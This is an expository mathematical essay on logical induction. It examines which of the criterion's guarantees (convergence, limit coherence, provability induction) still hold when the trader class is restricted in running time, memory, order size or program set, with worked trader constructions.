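# Which logical induction guarantees survive weaker traders and approximate prices

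## Markets, traders and the logical induction criterion

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to sentences of logic and mathematics that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method. The paper treats each probability as a market price and counts the prices as reasonable if no efficient trading strategy can win unlimited money from them while risking a limited sum. It derives many guarantees about the prices from this one condition. Levine (2026) still uses the condition in the same form in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, which offers it as a way for one program to hold graded confidence about what another will do before a proof is available.

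A computer can find the 87,653rd digit of π, but someone who has not calculated it and knows no shortcut can reasonably give the claim that it is a 7 a probability of about 10%. This conflicts with ordinary probability theory, which requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is, so the claim would have to be as certain as 1+1=2 before anyone had calculated a single digit. The problem has been known at least since I. J. Good's work of 1950. A theory of logical uncertainty has to allow the 10% until the calculation is done, and it also needs a standard by which 10% is a better answer than 90%.

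### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. On day n, the list Pₙ gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. Dividing the sequence into days separates what a reasoner has already worked out from what they could work out with more time. Most people know at once that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but with a long row of ones they have to stop and count, so they would only know the answer on a later day.

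A *deductive process* is a computable procedure that outputs, on each day n, a finite set Dₙ of theorems that includes all the earlier sets. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. A theorem whose shortest proof is a million characters long therefore appears on day one million. Logical induction is interesting largely because its prices can become accurate long before then.

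A *plausible world* on day n is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that makes everything in Dₙ true and respects "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives of propositional logic. It need not be mathematically possible. Until the deductive process has revealed enough, there is a plausible world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8, because ruling this out takes arithmetic. The test for plausibility is deliberately weak, so that a finite computation can carry it out for any finite set of sentences, whereas a test for full mathematical consistency would require knowledge that the reasoner lacks.

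### Traders

A *trader* is a rule that names, for each day, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. Its output is a formula, not a fixed order, since the quantities may depend on the prices up to and including that day's. A strategy for day n has the form

Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Each bracket stands for one share of a sentence bought at the day's price, and each ξ is the number of shares, negative for a sale. Each ξ is an expression built from rational numbers and past and present prices using addition, multiplication, maximum, and division by a value that is never less than 1. Every such expression varies continuously with the prices.

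If the quantity a trader buys or sells did not vary continuously with the price, there might be no suitable prices to set. Consider a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above trades at every price. If the quantity varies continuously, the trader neither buys nor sells at some price between one where it buys and one where it sells. Continuity in effect gives a trader access to the prices only to finite precision.

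The *trader class* is the set of traders that must be unable to exploit the market. In the original definition it contains every trader computable in polynomial time, meaning that some program, given n, writes down Tₙ in at most a fixed polynomial in n steps. This limit covers writing the formula but not computing the prices that go into it, which may take far longer.

### Exploitation

Suppose that a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share of it every day, and the deductive process reveals the theorem on day 10. Through day 9, the sentence is false in some plausible world, and in that world the trader is down by as much as $4.50. From day 10 onwards, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so each share is worth $1 and the trader is ahead by n times 50 cents after n days. The trader's possible loss therefore never exceeds $4.50, while its gain grows without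 limit.

The general definition follows this example from Garrabrant and colleagues. A trader *exploits* a market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above.

A trader can meet this definition without owning shares in any sentence that the deductive process ever proves. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the deductive process proves the theorem, φ or ψ is true in every remaining world, so the portfolio is worth at least $10 in each. If those prices persist, the trader can repeat the purchase for ever.

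The gain also does not have to occur in every plausible world. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, an online post, uses this fact to describe a trader that exploits any market with the same prices every day, even if those prices are coherent, so coherence is not enough to satisfy the logical induction criterion. The trader works through larger and larger sets of sentences, each of which must contain a very cheap one, and buys more and more shares at lower and lower prices. Its best-case worth has no upper bound. A market's *limit prices*, the values to which the prices of fixed sentences converge, would also be the same every day, so they fail the criterion even when the market that produced them satisfies it.

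### The criterion and the algorithm

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no trader computable in polynomial time exploits it. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

The logical induction criterion relaxes an older standard. Bruno de Finetti and Frank Ramsey defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. A bookmaker can construct a Dutch book from a single logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so the older standard requires logical omniscience. The logical induction criterion considers only traders that run in polynomial time, and it allows them to win any finite sum but not to win without limit. It doesn't determine the price on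 any particular day, and its consequences all concern the long run.

The algorithm behind the existence theorem lists all polynomial-time traders and makes copies of each with loss limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It then combines the copies into a weighted sum, giving the copy of the kth trader with limit b weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. If any trader exploits the market, so does this sum, because a tiny fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited and the losses of all the other copies together stay below $2. On each day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the sum's trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world; a fixed-point lemma guarantees that such prices exist. The total gain therefore stays below $1, so the sum does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader in it.

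### From guarantees to traders

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) argues informally that the criterion should lead to good prices because, if some efficient method detects a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use that method to exploit the market. Each proof makes this argument precise for one property. It assumes that the prices violate the property, constructs a trader that profits from the violation, checks that the trader runs in polynomial time, and concludes that the market is not a logical inductor.

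"Logical Induction" (2016) describes a trading strategy that compares the price p of a sentence φ with the price q of its double negation, "not not φ". The strategy buys q − p shares of φ and sells q − p shares of the double negation, reversing the two trades if q − p is negative. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the shares cancel and leave (q − p)² in cash. The paper uses the strategy only as an example, but a guarantee follows from it by a short derivation. A trader that repeats the strategy daily never loses, and its total gain is the sum of the squared gaps between the two prices. In a logical inductor that sum must be finite, so the gap shrinks to zero.

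This trader uses only two prices from a single day, never trades more than one share of either sentence, and takes hardly any time to write down. Any class of traders that contains it enforces the same guarantee, even if the class is otherwise weak.

Removing traders from the class lets in more markets. Since a guarantee must hold for every market that withstands the class, a smaller class can lose guarantees but never gain any. A guarantee can survive, however, even when its original proof fails. Suppose the rules allow only one sentence per order. This excludes the double-negation trader, so the proof that relies on it no longer works. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of any fixed sentence converges, using a trader that deals in that sentence alone, so the prices of a sentence and its double negation still have limits. If the limits differed by some amount ε, another trader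 could wait until both prices were close to their limits, then buy the cheaper sentence on odd days and sell the more expensive one on even days. It would never hold more than one unmatched share, and it would gain nearly ε every two days. The market could not withstand this trader, so the limits must be equal. This argument does not show that the sum of the squared price differences is finite.

The replacement can also fail if the sentence changes every day, because the price of the double negation may move overnight, before the trader can complete the pair. Neither proof then applies, so the guarantee is in doubt but not refuted. Refuting it would require a market that no trader in the class exploits but that still violates the property.

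The Alignment Forum post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* describes one such market. For any logical inductor P over Peano arithmetic, let φₙ be the sentence "Pₙ(φₙ) is less than 1/2". The prices Pₙ(φₙ) tend to 1/2. Let f(n) be the time it takes to compute Pₙ(φₙ). A second market is built the same way, but to withstand all traders that run in time polynomial in f(n). These traders can compute whether φₙ is true, so the second market's price for φₙ on day n approaches 1 when the sentence is true and 0 when it is false. Withstanding this larger class guarantees that accuracy, but withstanding only polynomial-time traders does not, because P withstands all of them and its price for φₙ on day n is still wrong by about 1/2.

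Both markets satisfy the original criterion, because the larger class includes the smaller. Their average does not, because its price for φₙ is close to 3/4 when the sentence is true and close to 1/4 when it is false, so a trader can exploit it by buying in the first case and selling in the second.

### Five ways for a trader class to be weak

"Weaker traders" can mean several things, and they do not damage the same proofs.

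Running time is the one that Garrabrant and colleagues discuss. They chose polynomial time because it has convenient closure properties, and they say that stricter notions of efficiency "would yield 'dumber' inductors with better runtimes". The 2017 version adds that the choice "is not crucial to the definition". The same construction works with linear-time traders, but some of the guarantees no longer hold. For example, if the sentence changes daily, the double-negation trader has to write down φₙ on day n, and if that takes n² steps, a linear-time class does not contain this trader. Sometimes the guarantees are only delayed. According to the post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a polynomial-time logical inductor read only on certain, rapidly thinning days is a logical inductor against exponential-time traders, provided that one thins out the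 deductive process in the same way. But waiting does not help with a guarantee about the price on day n itself, as the self-referring sentences above show.

Memory of past prices is a separate resource from running time. In the original definition, a strategy may refer to the price of any sentence on any day so far. The double-negation trader uses no past prices, but a trader that buys low and sells high needs them to keep track of its holdings, which depend on the prices at which it traded. In the convergence proof, its formula for day n repeats the same few lines n times, once for each day. A class whose strategies can refer only to the last ten days of prices excludes that formula, even if the class allows unlimited running time.

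The number of sentences a trader can include in one order matters for guarantees about how prices relate to each other. If φ and ψ exclude each other, the price of "φ or ψ" should equal the sum of their prices. The natural trader buys one side of this equation and sells the other. This takes three trades, whose payoffs cancel in every plausible world once the theorem that φ and ψ exclude each other has appeared. If the trader spreads these trades over three days, prices can change between them.

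Capping order size at the same amount every day does not stop exploitation by traders whose orders stay below some constant, because they can be scaled down to fit under the cap. If a trader exploits a market, a copy that trades a hundredth as much exploits it too, since the copy's worth has a lower bound closer to zero and still has no upper bound. The cap does affect traders whose orders grow without limit, though some of these can still build up a large holding through small daily purchases while the price stays favourable.

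Finally, a class may contain too few programs. The original class contains every program that keeps to some polynomial time limit, and the proofs depend on this whenever they turn an arbitrary efficient pattern into a trader. A designer could instead supply a fixed list of strategies or restrict the form of their formulas. Garrabrant and colleagues mention formulas that are piecewise linear in the prices as a possible variant. The double-negation trader fits that restriction because its orders are a difference of two prices, but a fixed list would contain it only if the designer included it.

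A practical system would probably be weak in more than one of these ways. Garrabrant and colleagues sketch a system that uses a limited domain and constant- and linear-time traders, and finds approximately stable prices by a standard method such as gradient descent. They leave open the empirical question of whether its prices would come to follow logical patterns.

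## Convergence and coherence in the limit

Two of the guarantees concern fixed sentences, whose prices the market revises daily. Garrabrant and colleagues' convergence theorem states that in a logical inductor the price of every sentence approaches a limit. Their limit coherence theorem states that these limit prices together obey the laws of probability. Both theorems cover sentences that the deductive process never settles. Their proofs use very different traders. The convergence proof uses one with a long memory, while the coherence proof uses traders that need no memory but must cover a great many combinations of sentences.

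### A trader that buys low and sells high

Suppose the price of φ never settles. Then there are rational numbers p and ε such that the price falls below p − ε on infinitely many days and rises above p + ε on infinitely many others. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 2ε each time whether or not φ is true. Turning this strategy into a trader that the rules allow requires solving two problems.

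The rule "buy below p − ε, otherwise do nothing" is not continuous in the price. Garrabrant and colleagues replace it with a buy signal that is 0 when the price is at or above p − ε/2 and rises linearly to 1 as the price falls to p − ε. A matching sell signal is 0 up to p + ε/2 and rises linearly to 1 at p + ε.

The trader must also limit its holdings. If it simply bought on every low day and sold on every high day, it might buy 10 shares in one low spell, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after. Each batch would make a profit, but the trader would risk more on each new batch than it had gained on the earlier ones, and in a world where φ is false the unsold shares are worth nothing. Its net worth would have no lower bound, so it would not exploit the market. The trader in the proof therefore keeps count of its shares. If it held H shares after yesterday's trade, today it buys

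(1 − H) · (buy signal) − H · (sell signal)

shares, where a negative number means a sale. It never buys more than it needs to reach one share and never sells more than it has, so H stays between 0 and 1.

The trader pays at least ε/2 less than p for each share it buys and receives at least ε/2 more than p for each share it sells. After buying and selling a total of V shares, it therefore has at least εV/2 − p in cash. If the price keeps moving below p − ε and above p + ε, the trader repeatedly buys until it holds one share and sells until it holds none, so V and its cash grow without limit. Any share it still holds is worth at least zero, so the trader never loses more than p dollars. Since its gain has no upper bound, the market is not a logical inductor.

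With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, for example, the trader starts buying at 45 cents and has a full share once the price is below 40. It starts selling at 55 cents and has sold everything once the price is above 60. Each full cycle earns it at least 10 cents.

This argument does not use the deductive process. The profit is in cash and would be the same if that process never produced a theorem, so a class of traders can enforce convergence without using any logic.

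The trader does need memory, since H depends on the price on every earlier day. Garrabrant and colleagues count 3n + 2 equations in the formula for day n. Writing them takes slightly more than linear time, because each price is labeled with a day number of about log n digits. A strict linear-time limit would therefore exclude the trader as written, but would probably allow it if the notation referred to "the day before" instead of a numbered day.

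A rule that formulas must be piecewise linear in the prices would also exclude this trader, because it multiplies its holdings H by a signal and both depend on prices. The proof still works if the trader instead buys the smaller of 1 − H and the buy signal, and sells the smaller of H and the sell signal. Taking a minimum keeps the formula piecewise linear. The trader's holdings still stay between 0 and 1, and they still reach 1 once the price falls below p − ε and 0 once it rises above p + ε.

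The proof uses a separate trader for each sentence and each pair of numbers p and ε. The polynomial-time class contains all these traders, but a much smaller class would do, because one program can run them together. The program lists every combination of a sentence, a p and an ε, and on day n it runs the first n traders on the list, giving the jth one weight 2⁻ʲ. As in the algorithm behind the existence theorem, the weighted sum exploits any market that one of its members exploits. The formula has on the order of n² lines, which is still polynomial. Any class that contains this trader enforces convergence for every sentence, though possibly extremely slowly, since the thirtieth trader on the list trades only about a billionth of a share.

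Giving traders more than polynomial time does not change which limits are possible. The exponential-time inductor described in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* takes its prices from a subsequence of a polynomial-time inductor's days. Every subsequence of a convergent sequence has the same limit, so the two inductors have the same limit prices.

The theorem gives no date by which a price will have settled, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule could give one, even for provable sentences. Suppose a computable function named, for each provable sentence and each margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin and a day past the named date on which the price is below 1 by more than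 that margin. One of the searches would always succeed, since the price of an unprovable sentence has a limit below 1. But no algorithm can decide provability in arithmetic, so no such function exists.

### What a shorter memory can enforce

If a trader's formulas may refer only to today's and yesterday's prices, the convergence trader is impossible, but a simpler one can still profit from price changes. Let xₙ be the price of φ on day n, and let the trader buy xₙ₋₁ − xₙ shares each day from day 2, so that it buys after a fall and sells after a rise. These orders add up to x₁ − x_N shares after day N, so the holding stays between −1 and 1 even though the trader does not track it.

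Let w be 1 in a world where φ is true and 0 in a world where it is false. Adding up the cash and the value of the shares gives the trader's net worth after day N as

½ · [(x₂ − x₁)² + … + (x_N − x_{N−1})²] + ½ · [(w − x_N)² − (w − x₁)²].

The second term lies between −½ and ½, so the trader never loses more than 50 cents. Apart from that term, it earns half the sum of the squared price changes. In a logical inductor, the sum of squared changes is therefore finite for every sentence.

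The same sum appears in research on how people revise their beliefs. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that the movement of a Bayesian's belief, measured by squared changes, equals on average the reduction in their uncertainty, measured by x(1 − x) for a belief x. This is equivalent to saying that the trader above breaks even on average against a Bayesian. A Bayesian who starts at 50% therefore has an expected total movement of at most 0.25. The logical induction criterion requires only that the total be finite.

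A finite sum rules out lasting jumps but not slow oscillation. If the price alternated between 0.3 and 0.7 every day, the trader would earn 8 cents a day for ever. Suppose instead that the price moves back and forth between 0.3 and 0.7 by at most 1/n on day n. The steps 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an infinite sum, so the price can keep oscillating for ever. Their squares add up to only about 1.64, so the trader earns at most about 82 cents from them, plus or minus at most 20 cents from the second term.

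The full convergence trader, with p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, earns at least 10 cents per cycle from the same prices. Each cycle takes about 2.2 times as many days as the one before because the steps keep shrinking. By day one million, the trader has completed about 15 cycles and made at least about $1.50. Its total gains grow more and more slowly, but without limit.

Extending the memory from one day to ten would not help much, because the price in this example hardly moves over ten late days. A single price from long ago is more useful. Suppose a trader acts only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each time buys a number of shares equal to the price on its last trading day minus today's price. The calculation above still applies, with prices on trading days replacing daily prices. The price travels about 0.69 between two trading days, and a full cycle is 0.8, so the price usually ends up about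 0.1 away from where it was. The sum of the squared changes is therefore infinite, and the trader exploits the market. A different market could avoid being exploited by this trader if its price returned to exactly 50 cents on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and swung in between.

A trader can exploit the slow oscillation without using past prices if the size of its orders depends on the date. On each day n, it buys 1/n of a share if the price is below 0.45 and sells 1/n of a share if the price is above 0.55, with the cutoffs smoothed to keep the formula continuous. In each cycle, the price moves a total of about 0.3 while below 0.45 and about 0.3 while above 0.55, so the trader buys and sells about 0.3 shares and gains about 7 cents. Its purchases and sales balance only because the oscillation is regular.

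An irregular market can defeat this trader by making its possible loss unlimited. The price could stay at 0.3 until the trader was $10 in debt, move to 0.7 for a while, then return to 0.3 until the debt was $100, and so on. Choosing different order sizes does not help. If the sizes add up to a finite total, the gain is finite too, and if they don't, some market can keep the price low long enough to create any debt. The convergence trader stops buying at one share no matter how long the price stays low, and it needs its memory to determine when to stop.

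This argument works against only one schedule of order sizes at a time. It does not provide a single computable market whose prices keep swinging despite every trader without memory, so for a class of such traders convergence is in doubt but not refuted. A trader can also use running time to make up for some of the missing memory. Because the market is computable, the trader can recalculate an old price once enough days have passed for the calculation to fit within its time limit. It generally can't recover the most recent prices this way, and it needs those prices to work out its current holdings.

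### A limited set of thresholds

A designer who supplies a fixed list of strategies can include only a finite number of thresholds. Suppose that for each sentence the list contains convergence traders with ε = 0.05 and p = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. The trader at p gains without limit if the price keeps moving back and forth between clearly below p − 0.025 and clearly above p + 0.025. The price can therefore keep swinging only if it does not do this for any p on the list.

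Suppose the price swings between 0.375 and 0.525. Traders with p = 0.4 or lower never buy, because the price never falls low enough. The trader with p = 0.5 buys its share when the price drops below 0.475, but never sells, because the price never rises high enough. Traders with higher p also buy once and then hold. None of these traders makes more than a bounded gain, so the swings can continue forever.

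The widest band in which the price can swing is 0.15 wide. Any wider band extends more than 0.025 on both sides of some p on the list, so the trader at that p would exploit the market. In general, the maximum width is the spacing between thresholds plus ε. If the traders waited until the price was a full ε away from p before trading, the band could be 0.2 wide.

Cutting the list of thresholds therefore weakens convergence gradually. The price eventually stays within a narrow band instead of approaching a single value. To narrow the band to one cent, the designer could use ε = 0.005 and a spacing of 0.005, which takes 199 traders per sentence.

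### The four coherence traders

By the limit coherence theorem, the limit prices define a probability distribution over all worlds consistent with the theory, with the limit price of φ as the probability that φ is true. If the theory includes the axioms of first-order logic, this is a distribution over all the ways of completing the theory. The proof uses a 1964 result by Haim Gaifman that three conditions are enough: every theorem has price 1, every refutable sentence has price 0, and if φ and ψ exclude each other, the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their prices. Garrabrant and colleagues need one trader for each of the first two conditions and two for the third, because the price of "φ or ψ" can be either too high or too low.

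| Violation in the limit prices | Trade on each day |
|---|---|
| A theorem φ costs less than 1 − ε | Buy one share of φ |
| A refutable sentence φ costs more than ε | Sell one share of φ |
| φ and ψ exclude each other, and "φ or ψ" costs less than the two together by more than ε | Buy one share of "φ or ψ", sell one each of φ and ψ |
| φ and ψ exclude each other, and "φ or ψ" costs more than the two together by more than ε | Sell one share of "φ or ψ", buy one each of φ and ψ |

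Each trader waits until a day s when the deductive process has revealed enough to prove the relevant fact by propositional logic and the prices are close enough to their limits that the violation is present every day from then on. It then makes the same trade every day. Since the shares in the last two rows cancel, the trader gains more than ε a day in all four cases, so after n days it has gained at least ε(n − s). The shorter 2017 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues describes the proof as a translation of the standard Dutch book arguments into the language of traders.

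Even a very weak class of traders can contain these, because they choose what to buy without looking at prices and have no memory. The day s is a fixed number in the program, and writing down the order takes about log n steps, roughly the time it takes to write the date. Each order involves at most three sentences, and the traders never trade more than one share of any sentence.

The polynomial-time class contains a version of each trader for every s, and the proof only needs the right one to exist. A designer's fixed list of strategies may lack that version, because nobody knows the right value of s in advance. A version that starts too early can lose money by buying "φ or ψ" and selling φ and ψ while their prices still err in the opposite direction. It then loses money every day until the error reverses, and its losses are unlimited if the error never does.

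A designer can avoid this problem by making the order depend on the day's prices. Let Δ be the price of φ plus the price of ψ, minus the price of "φ or ψ". Once the trader has checked that φ and ψ exclude each other, it buys Δ shares of "φ or ψ" and sells Δ shares each of φ and ψ, or does the reverse if Δ is negative. Like the double-negation trader, it gains Δ² and can't lose. If its total gain in a market never exceeds $1, a gap of 10 cents or more can occur on at most 100 days after the trader starts. If the check takes longer than the trader's time limit for a single day, the trader can start later, when the limit is long enough.

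This version does not rely on convergence. The original traders need the violation to persist every day, which is guaranteed only because the prices converge, whereas this one earns Δ² whenever a gap appears. Coherence can therefore survive even if a trader class has too little memory to enforce convergence. The price of φ might then drift up and down forever, but the price of "not φ" would have to drift the opposite way so that their sum still approached 1. Likewise, the prices of any fixed finite set of sentences get ever closer to being coherent, even if they never settle on particular values.

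Garrabrant and colleagues also prove both theorems much more briefly in an appendix, using the guarantees about timely learning. Those proofs are less useful for a weak class of traders, because the guarantees rely on a trader that imitates a sequence of other traders and tracks which of their investments have paid off. The longer proofs show that much simpler traders are enough.

Limit coherence is also a fairly weak guarantee about any particular day. Suppose a program outputs a number on input 7. The claims that this number is 0 and that it is 1 can't both be true, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could assign 100% to both until it had run the program and still be coherent in the limit. Ruling this out for new sentences as they come up requires the timely guarantees, whose traders have to write down a different set of sentences each day. Limit coherence also isn't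 unique to logical induction, since an algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 has it too.

### Someone has to trade each combination

The coherence traders use little time and no memory, but each one trades on only a few sentences. A class can contain many of them and still miss an obvious profit if no trader in the class trades on the right sentences together.

Let A, B and C be sentences such that all eight combinations of their truth values are consistent with the theory. Suppose that every day each sentence costs 50 cents and, for each pair, the sentence "exactly one of the two is true" costs 90 cents.

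These prices fit a probability distribution in which A alone is true with probability 45%, B alone with 45%, both with 5% and neither with 5%. If the market also prices the other combinations of A and B by this distribution, a trader that deals only in A, B and their combinations cannot exploit it. Every trade then has an expected value of zero. A trader that never risks more than $1 can never be more than $19 ahead in any of the four cases, because each case has a probability of at least 5% and a larger gain would make the expected value positive. The same is true of the other two pairs.

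A trader can make a riskless profit by selling one share of each of the three pair sentences. If A, B and C all have the same truth value, none of the pair sentences is true. Otherwise exactly two are true, because one of A, B and C differs from the other two. The trader therefore receives $2.70 and pays out at most $2, gaining at least 70 cents every day. The strategy requires no theorem from the deductive process, no past prices and no calculation.

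Limiting the number of sentences per order would not protect this market. Its prices stay the same from day to day, so a trader could sell the three pair sentences on three successive days and make the same profit. The market is safe from the first group of traders because each is restricted to its own pair, and the mistake appears only when someone compares all three pairs.

The four coherence traders would also miss the mistake if the market priced only these six sentences. None of the six is a theorem or refutable, and no two exclude each other, so none of the conditions in the table applies. In a market that prices every sentence, the four types of trader correct the mistake indirectly. They force the prices of the eight combinations of A, B and C to add up to 1, and the price of each pair sentence to equal the sum of the prices of the four combinations in which it is true. Every combination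 makes either two of the pair sentences true or none, so their three prices can total at most $2. A practical system with a limited domain may not price those eight combinations, in which case it would need a trader that trades the three pair sentences directly.

Finding out which bundles a system needs can be hard. Even with one sentence, the search includes deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be true. If a long formula costs 50 cents, selling it is riskless exactly when no assignment of truth values makes it true, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for testing this in general.

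The coherence proof doesn't need to search for a bundle that can't lose, because the polynomial-time class contains a trader with the right bundle written into its program. A fixed list may not include such a trader, but its designer could add a program that works through all finite sets of sentences, checks each one for as many days as it takes, and starts to trade whenever it finds a bundle that can't lose. This program would eventually find every such bundle, but the number of possible truth assignments doubles with each independent sentence, so checking 50 of them directly would involve about 10¹⁵ cases.

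## Learning provable patterns on time

The guarantees about timely learning constrain the prices of new sentences before their proofs appear, which limit coherence does not. Garrabrant and colleagues call the basic guarantee *provability induction*. Suppose a program writes down a theorem φₙ for each n, in a number of steps polynomial in n. A logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n then approaches 1 as n grows, no matter how long the proofs are. If the program instead writes down refutable sentences, the price approaches 0.

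"Logical Induction" gives the example of a slow program, prg, that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory can't prove this for all inputs at once. Let φₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Running prg on input n proves φₙ, so each φₙ is a theorem. If the run takes 2ⁿ days, the deductive process needs about a billion days to reveal φ₃₀. But φ₃₀ is quick to write down, since it is φ₂₉ with one number changed. By provability induction, for large enough n, the market prices φₙ close to $1 by day n, when the run still has almost 2ⁿ days to go. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

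### Buying theorems before their proofs

Suppose the guarantee fails, so that for some ε > 0 the price of φₙ on day n is below 1 − ε on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share of φₙ on such a day, wait until φₙ is proved, and gain at least ε. It could repeat this forever without ever having more than $1 at stake.

A trader's profit can grow extremely slowly. Suppose the proof of φₙ appears on day 2ⁿ and the price is always 90 cents. A trader that buys φ₄ on day 4 collects on day 16. It then buys φ₁₆ and collects on day 65,536. Its third purchase pays out on a day whose number has 19,729 digits, bringing its total profit to 30 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that cleverer traders would profit sooner, but, as with convergence, the theorem doesn't give a date by which prices must become accurate.

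The trader in their full proof can hold parts of shares in many sentences at once. On day n it buys

(1 − U) · (buy signal)

shares of φₙ, where U is the number of shares it has bought whose proofs it has not yet confirmed. The buy signal is the convergence trader's with p = 1, so it starts below 1 − ε/2 and reaches 1 at 1 − ε. The trader therefore never holds more than one unconfirmed share in total.

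To work out U, the trader must determine whether today's theorems imply φᵢ by propositional logic. This may require searching through a huge number of truth assignments, but the trader has only polynomial time. It therefore counts φᵢ as unconfirmed until a check limited to n steps succeeds. The check can fail even when a proof has already appeared, but it never succeeds when none has. Because the limit rises every day, the trader eventually confirms every theorem.

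Suppose the trader has bought V shares by day n. At least V − 1 of them are confirmed, and each of these has gained at least ε/2. The unconfirmed ones can lose only what they cost, which is less than $1. The trader's net worth is therefore at least

(ε/2)(V − 1) − 1.

V also grows without limit. If it didn't, there would be a day after which the trader bought less than half a share in total. The trader would eventually confirm everything it had bought before that day, leaving room for at least half a share, and it would buy that half share the next time the price fell below 1 − ε. This is a contradiction, so V grows without limit and the trader exploits the market.

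### What the bookkeeping costs

On day n, the trader needs the text of φₙ, a record of its earlier purchases, and the results of its checks. As in the convergence proof, the formula for day n has to repeat all the earlier purchases, but here each one involves a different sentence.

In the published version, a single check takes on the order of n² steps, and a trader that redoes the checks for every sentence and every past day needs on the order of n⁴. The proof works because n⁴ is polynomial, but a class of traders limited to n² steps would exclude this trader as written.

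The same argument works with a trader that needs fewer steps. Its formula keeps a running total of unconfirmed shares, so each purchase is added once and removed once. The trader also replaces the separate checks with one routine that goes through all the sentences in turn. It runs this routine for n steps on day n and counts a sentence as confirmed from day i if the routine confirmed it within its first i steps. In the prg example, the trader then spends most of its steps writing out n short sentences, which takes about n log n steps. A class of traders allowed n² steps a day contains this trader, so it is large enough to give the guarantee on day n itself.

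A trader that can't refer to past prices can't keep the running total, but it can still trade on a fixed schedule if the proofs arrive soon enough. Suppose the deductive process proves φₙ by day 2n. On day n, let the trader buy (1 − x)/n shares of φₙ, where x is that day's price. The purchase costs at most 1/(4n) dollars, because x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4. Only sentences bought in the latter half of the days so far can still be unproved, so the trader never has more than 25 cents at stake. Each purchase eventually gains (1 − x)²/n dollars.

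These gains add up to an unlimited sum if the price is below 90 cents on one day in ten, but not if it is low only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Another trader without memory could buy a full share on just those days, but the low prices could instead fall on irregular days. Without memory, then, this method enforces good prices on most days, but the guarantee for every late day is in doubt.

### How a time limit turns into a delay

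The traders' time limit determines which sequences the market must learn by day n, because a trader can't buy a sentence it hasn't had time to write down. Suppose writing φₖ takes k³ steps. A polynomial-time trader can have k³ steps on day k, so the original class of traders enforces the price of φₖ on time. A trader with n² steps on day n can first write φₖ on about day k^1.5, and a linear-time trader on about day k³. For the 10,000th sentence, these are days 10⁶ and 10¹².

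These figures leave out constant factors and bookkeeping. If a trader has to write all the earlier sentences again each day, it needs about k⁴/4 steps to get to φₖ. The dates then become about k²/2 and k⁴/4, or day 50 million and day 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for the 10,000th sentence. If the rules let a trader reuse the previous day's formula, it has to write only the new sentence, and the original dates hold.

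Some markets actually have this delay. The algorithm behind the existence theorem gives a price of 0 to every sentence that its combined traders don't trade that day. Suppose a designer runs it with only quadratic-time traders, listed so that their constant factors grow very slowly. On day n, none of the first n traders can write a sentence much longer than n² characters. Now let φₖ be "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even", with 2k³ ones. Every φₖ is a theorem, but its price is 0 until close to day k^1.5. The market withstands the whole quadratic-time class, so the day-k guarantee fails for that class.

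A slower class of traders can still learn the sequence later. On day n, a trader can spend n steps running the program that produces the sentences, then trade the latest one it has finished. This works for any computable sequence of theorems, including one in which φₖ takes 2ᵏ steps to write. In that example, the price of φₖ is nearly right by about day 2ᵏ, ignoring overhead.

Polynomial time is convenient because it makes the exact schedule of sentences unimportant. If a program can write φₙ in polynomial time, another can write φ₂ₙ, φ_{n²} or φ_{10n³+3} in polynomial time too. Provability induction applies to each of these sequences, so a logical inductor eventually prices φ_{n²} correctly by day n. For example, it prices the 10,000th sentence correctly by day 100 if it has learned the pattern by then. With linear time, the schedule matters. If φₖ takes k steps to write, φ_{n²} takes n²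 steps, and a linear-time trader can't write it on day n. Each theorem about a linear-time inductor would therefore have to state how quickly the sentences appear. Polynomial time also lets a trader repeat n earlier trades, since this only multiplies the work by about n.

### Reading the market on fewer days

Applying the same kind of re-indexing to the whole market gives the exponential-time inductor from the previous sections. It keeps only a polynomial-time inductor's prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion, and so on) and the theorems revealed up to each of those days.

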